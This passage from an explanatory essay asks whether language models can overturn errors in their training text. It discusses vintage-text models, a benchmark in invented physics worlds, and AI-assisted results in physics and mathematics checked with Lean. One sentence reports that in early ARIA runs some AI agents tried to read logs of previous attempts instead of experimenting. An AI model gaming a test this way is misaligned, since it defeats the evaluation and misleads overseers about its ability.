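where *g* is the strength of gravity. Everything falls at the same rate because the two masses are equal, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Any objects the physicist lets go of seem to fall to the floor together, whatever their weight, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing, which makes the equality of the two masses unsurprising.

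Zahavy thinks a modern model given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions could plausibly work out the rest. It might even do so faster than Einstein did. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. It took two years to find the mistake. To come up with the principle itself, Zahavy believes AI needs something like a physical simulation in which it can act, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

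An experiment with simulated planets supports part of this. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and others trained a model on many artificial solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model learned to predict the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of finding the single law behind them.

But a model might still have something to work from without an error in the data. Zahavy accepts that a model searching the scientific literature could notice the conflict over the speed of light that led to special relativity. Einstein's search for a theory of gravity also began with a conflict between theories, which a check for coherence could find but not resolve.

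A model may also not need physical experience to reach Einstein's principle. Einstein said words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that describes how one person found the idea. People had written about falling and being pushed back into a moving seat long before 1907, and an ordinary sentence can express the thought that a falling person feels no weight. Zahavy gives reasons to expect the jump to be difficult for a language model, but does not prove that it is impossible.

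The writer Ian Leslie, commenting on Zahavy's paper, points to the convictions that guide scientists when data can't settle a question. Michael Faraday's Christian faith, for instance, led him to expect a unity behind nature's separate forces. A model could pick up the many such convictions in old books. Choosing the fruitful ones is harder, since the belief in the planet Vulcan was also a conviction about how nature must work.

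Results in mathematics since Zahavy's paper also weaken the claim. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. Mullainathan calls the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas already in the literature.

### Reasoning inside invented physics

Vintage models are too weak to test Zahavy's claim properly, but researchers can reverse the experiment. They can give a strong modern model a description of a world in which today's physics is false, and see whether it stops using the physics that nearly all its training text supports. Dong Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026) did this with three such worlds.

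In the simplest world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so *F* = *mv* replaces *F* = *ma*. A pushed block reaches full speed at once and stops when the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent per second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup and the size of an orbit.

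The models never saw these rules. They received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to do the following, in a fresh session each time:

1. Find rules that explain all the observations, without using words such as "acceleration" or "energy".
2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review the earlier steps for mistakes.

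A trial passed only if the first three steps were all correct. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be well organised. Each model had five trials in each world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to speed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These low scores understate how often the model found the right rules. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. If the grading had ignored repetition and organisation, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. A language model can therefore use a dozen observations to infer a law that contradicts standard physics. The achievement is smaller than Einstein's, because the prompt supplied the relevant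 observations and asked for new rules. The training text also describes similar laws, since students often believe that a constant force produces a constant speed.

However, the models kept returning to familiar physics. Gemini went back to *F* = *ma* in four of its five trials in the first world. In Aristotle's world, where empty space is impossible, Claude predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber instead of rejecting the question.

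In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common error was to treat energy as the thing that decays and calculate the rest from it. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 20 cm to each side, and the swing shrinks by 1 per cent per second. After 50 seconds, it should be 20 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 12.1 cm. A model that applies the new decay law to the energy instead, then calculates the swing from the standard physics rule that energy is proportional to the square of the swing, gets 15.6 cm.

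The final review seldom helped. In each world, the model reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the trials where an earlier step contained one. Replacing a whole period's theory takes many steps, and a model will have trouble doing it if it cannot detect where old assumptions have entered its own reasoning.

Each model had only five trials, and the scoring was strict, since using a forbidden word even to reject it counted as a failure. Tests of this kind can also leak information about the answers. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, had AI agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting.

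### Small models, poor text and limits of principle

Today's vintage models could fail for several reasons unrelated to imitation itself, including the quality of their training text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine scans of old books reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 per cent.

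The text may also lack the science that a model, or a physicist, would need to find general relativity. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, but Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13 per cent from a collection of Royal Society papers.

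Levine and colleagues built a control that helps separate these causes. They trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The same comparison could be made for discovery. If a twin trained on texts about relativity can't follow the argument from the accelerating box to the bending of light, then a vintage model's failure to invent that argument shows only that both models are too small.

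Larger vintage models will help only up to a point, because nobody can produce more text from before 1911. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than the systems that now do research mathematics. Developers could try to close the gap by training it to reason through computer-generated mathematics problems, which would improve its skill without exposing it to any later physics.

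Some errors of a period would remain even then. In the 1890s, physicists calculated that the Sun could have shone for only tens of millions of years, while many geologists thought that the Earth's rocks had taken far longer to form. A capable model trained on that text could identify the conflict, and might even rate the geologists' estimate as more likely. But it could not have confirmed that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, because nobody had yet done the experiments that revealed the energy inside atoms.

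## New results that contradict what specialists had assumed

Vintage models are too weak to show whether a language model can overturn what the specialists of its period believed. But in 2026, much stronger models trained on modern text produced results in physics and mathematics that nobody had written down before. These results are evidence against the second premise of the argument from repetition, that a model can state only what is in its sources.

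### Gluon amplitudes that were supposed to be zero

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find how likely gluons are to scatter off each other in a particular way, physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. In the simplest kind of calculation, known as tree level, physicists use a textbook argument to conclude that the amplitude is zero if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus.

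The argument starts from the amplitude for *n* gluons, which contains *n* vectors that describe their spins. Each has to be multiplied by another spin vector or by a momentum. Physicists can choose a reference direction that makes every product of two spin vectors zero, so a nonzero term would need a momentum for each of the *n* vectors. The calculation supplies at most *n* − 2, so every term is zero. But the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way, because this choice of direction then involves dividing by zero.

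Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, call this alignment half-collinear. It requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a hypothetical spacetime with two time dimensions and two space dimensions, so no particle collider could produce it. Physicists study such cases because they can reveal hidden structure in the theory.

Many physicists, though not all, believed that these amplitudes vanish. Guevara and colleagues write that physicists often presumed this. Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) says "sometimes presumed", and reports that three of the Guevara paper's authors already thought otherwise. The physicist Edward Witten had noted years earlier where such amplitudes could be nonzero, and physicists already knew of a nonzero one for three gluons. A simplified version of the theory also contained a puzzle. The tree-level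 amplitudes should reproduce the rich set of solutions to its equations, but the few amplitudes that physicists believed to be nonzero seemed too simple to do so.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes who did what. The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the last of these had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, greatly simplified the expressions for the case in which one minus gluon decays into several plus gluons. It then guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Leaving out some standard factors, the amplitude is a product of *n* − 2 terms of the form

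(*a* + *b*)/2,

where *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. With six gluons there are four such terms. If *a* and *b* have opposite signs in any of them, the amplitude is zero, and otherwise it is 1 or −1.

An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. They confirmed that the formula agrees with a standard method for building amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer, and that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy approaches zero. An earlier ChatGPT model had failed at the same simplification the previous spring.

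GPT-5.2 cannot have copied the formula, because no source contained it. But the model did not discover that the textbook conclusion was too broad. The physicists had chosen the half-collinear case and calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons before the model found its formula. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) likewise credits people with knowing where to look and the model with spotting the pattern.

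The textbooks also need only a small correction. According to *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), the amplitudes for more than three gluons still vanish in general, with exceptions in the half-collinear case. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports a similar exception for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Researchers found this exception with help from GPT-5.2 Pro.

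### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The model had a larger role in a result about linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply many shops from several warehouses. Each limit rules out some plans, and the remaining plans form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that may have thousands of dimensions. If there is a best plan, one can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method, a popular algorithm, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches a best plan, so its speed depends partly on how many edges apart two corners can be.

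In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch proposed that a walk of at most *n* − *d* edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron with *n* sides and *d* dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is exactly how many it takes to get from one corner to the opposite one. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010, but his counterexamples exceeded the limit by only a few per cent. Mathematicians then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows longer walks but still limits their length by some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*.

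Specialists did not agree on whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that some researchers in the field expected it to be true and others false, but most would not have bet either way.

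On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by an unnamed internal model. The disproof describes a family of polyhedra in which the distance between corners grows faster than any polynomial. Huiberts quotes an AI model's estimate that the smallest of these shapes has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. No computer could have found such a shape by trying examples, so the disproof had to come from general reasoning.

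It is less clear how much people contributed. OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the work took or how far researchers steered it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

The disproof settled an open question more than it corrected a falsehood, since specialists had not treated the conjecture as fact. It contradicted only those who had expected the conjecture to be true. But it is stronger evidence than the gluon formula that a model can go beyond its sources. The training text contained opinions on both sides and no proof, so the model could not have settled the question by adopting the majority opinion or that of the best-informed expert.

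Another of OpenAI's results contradicted a firmer expectation. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least roughly *n* log *n* steps, and many computer scientists came to expect they were right. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to papers that OpenAI released in October, lists a method that takes fewer. The improvement may have no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses a related method for computing Fourier transforms, which replaces log *n* with log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999, and does not expect anyone to deploy it soon.

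### How a computer checks a proof

Huiberts had not read the Hirsch disproof but believed it because it came with a certificate from Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and ultimately from a few basic axioms. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many people believe the conclusion.

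Such a check can cover proofs too long for anyone to read. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, came with 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

In mathematics, Lean provides the independent standard that the third premise of the argument from repetition requires. People chose the axioms, but the axioms don't include anyone's opinion about distances between corners. A proof can therefore contradict a belief held by everyone who accepts those axioms.

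However, the kernel checks only the statement as written in Lean, which may not be what mathematicians had in mind. For example, Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0 when the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and Lean will accept a proof of the easy one.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, raise this concern about OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that they match takes much less work than checking a proof by hand. For a major result related to the Riemann hypothesis, the paper was 199 pages long, but the formal statement was only nine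 lines and used a standard definition.

Human readers still have to check the results that lack a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of these results "could have issues". It had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and they consider that rate of repair normal for research mathematics.

### How many open problems AI has settled

These results are part of a much larger trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found in early December that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four.

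Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples. These counts do not support the idea that AI systems succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general claim.

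Many of the other results confirmed what specialists expected, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. On the same day as the Hirsch disproof, OpenAI also released a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, a claim about patterns in collections of sets. So the number of solved problems is good evidence of whether models can produce new knowledge, but it is much larger than the number of times they have shown specialists to be wrong.

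### New conclusions from old methods

The second premise is therefore false as a general claim about language models, although the models did rely heavily on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found this technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

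This is in a sense recombination, but human mathematicians also build proofs out of known techniques, and a new combination can lead to a conclusion that none of the techniques' inventors had reached. ChatGPT did something different for Lupsasca, who co-wrote the gluon paper, on an earlier problem about the magnetic fields around pulsars. According to Harvard, it solved the equation in 11 minutes with an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s. The key step was already in print, and the model's contribution was to find it and apply it.

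None of this shows that imitation alone is enough for a model to correct the falsehoods in human text. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, and it has not said exactly how it trained the internal model behind the mathematical results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave that model about 4,000 problems in October. It produced results on fewer than one in ten, and some of those results settled only special cases.

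A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if a reliable checker can pick out its correct answers. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A correct proof would probably lose a vote among the attempts, because a mistake that occurs in 1 per cent of them would get ten times as many votes. But if a perfect checker examines 3,000 attempts, the chance that it finds at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

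The checker has to be extremely accurate for this to work. If it accepts 1 per cent of the bad proofs, then in 3,000 attempts it will accept about 30 bad proofs and about 3 good ones, so roughly nine out of ten accepted proofs will be wrong. A language model that judges whether an answer sounds right makes mistakes far more often than Lean's kernel.

### Everyday falsehoods that a program could check

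Some popular errors are mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic, and a model that can run programs can check them almost as strictly as a proof would. Many people think a group needs well over a hundred people for an even chance that two of them share a birthday. A few lines of code show that 23 are enough, even if most of the training text is wrong about it.

The Monty Hall problem is another example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door and offers a switch. A simulation shows that switching wins two times out of three, though many people believe it makes no difference. But the program must simulate the right game. If the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal no prize, switching wins only half the time. A model that recognised the puzzle and simulated the usual version would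 correctly solve the wrong problem, much as a Lean proof can be valid but prove a mistranslated conjecture.

Calculation can only partly check other falsehoods. A program can confirm that the Great Wall of China is too narrow to see from the Moon, but it has to use measurements made by people. The calculation is still valuable because someone who repeats the myth has probably never compared those measurements, and the people who took the measurements were not trying to settle the question.

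Finding out whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis requires evidence from people's hands. Calculation can't settle the question, and a reward based on web searches is only as accurate as the pages they find. The American doctor Donald Unger cracked the knuckles of only one hand for about fifty years, and in 1998 he reported no arthritis in either hand.
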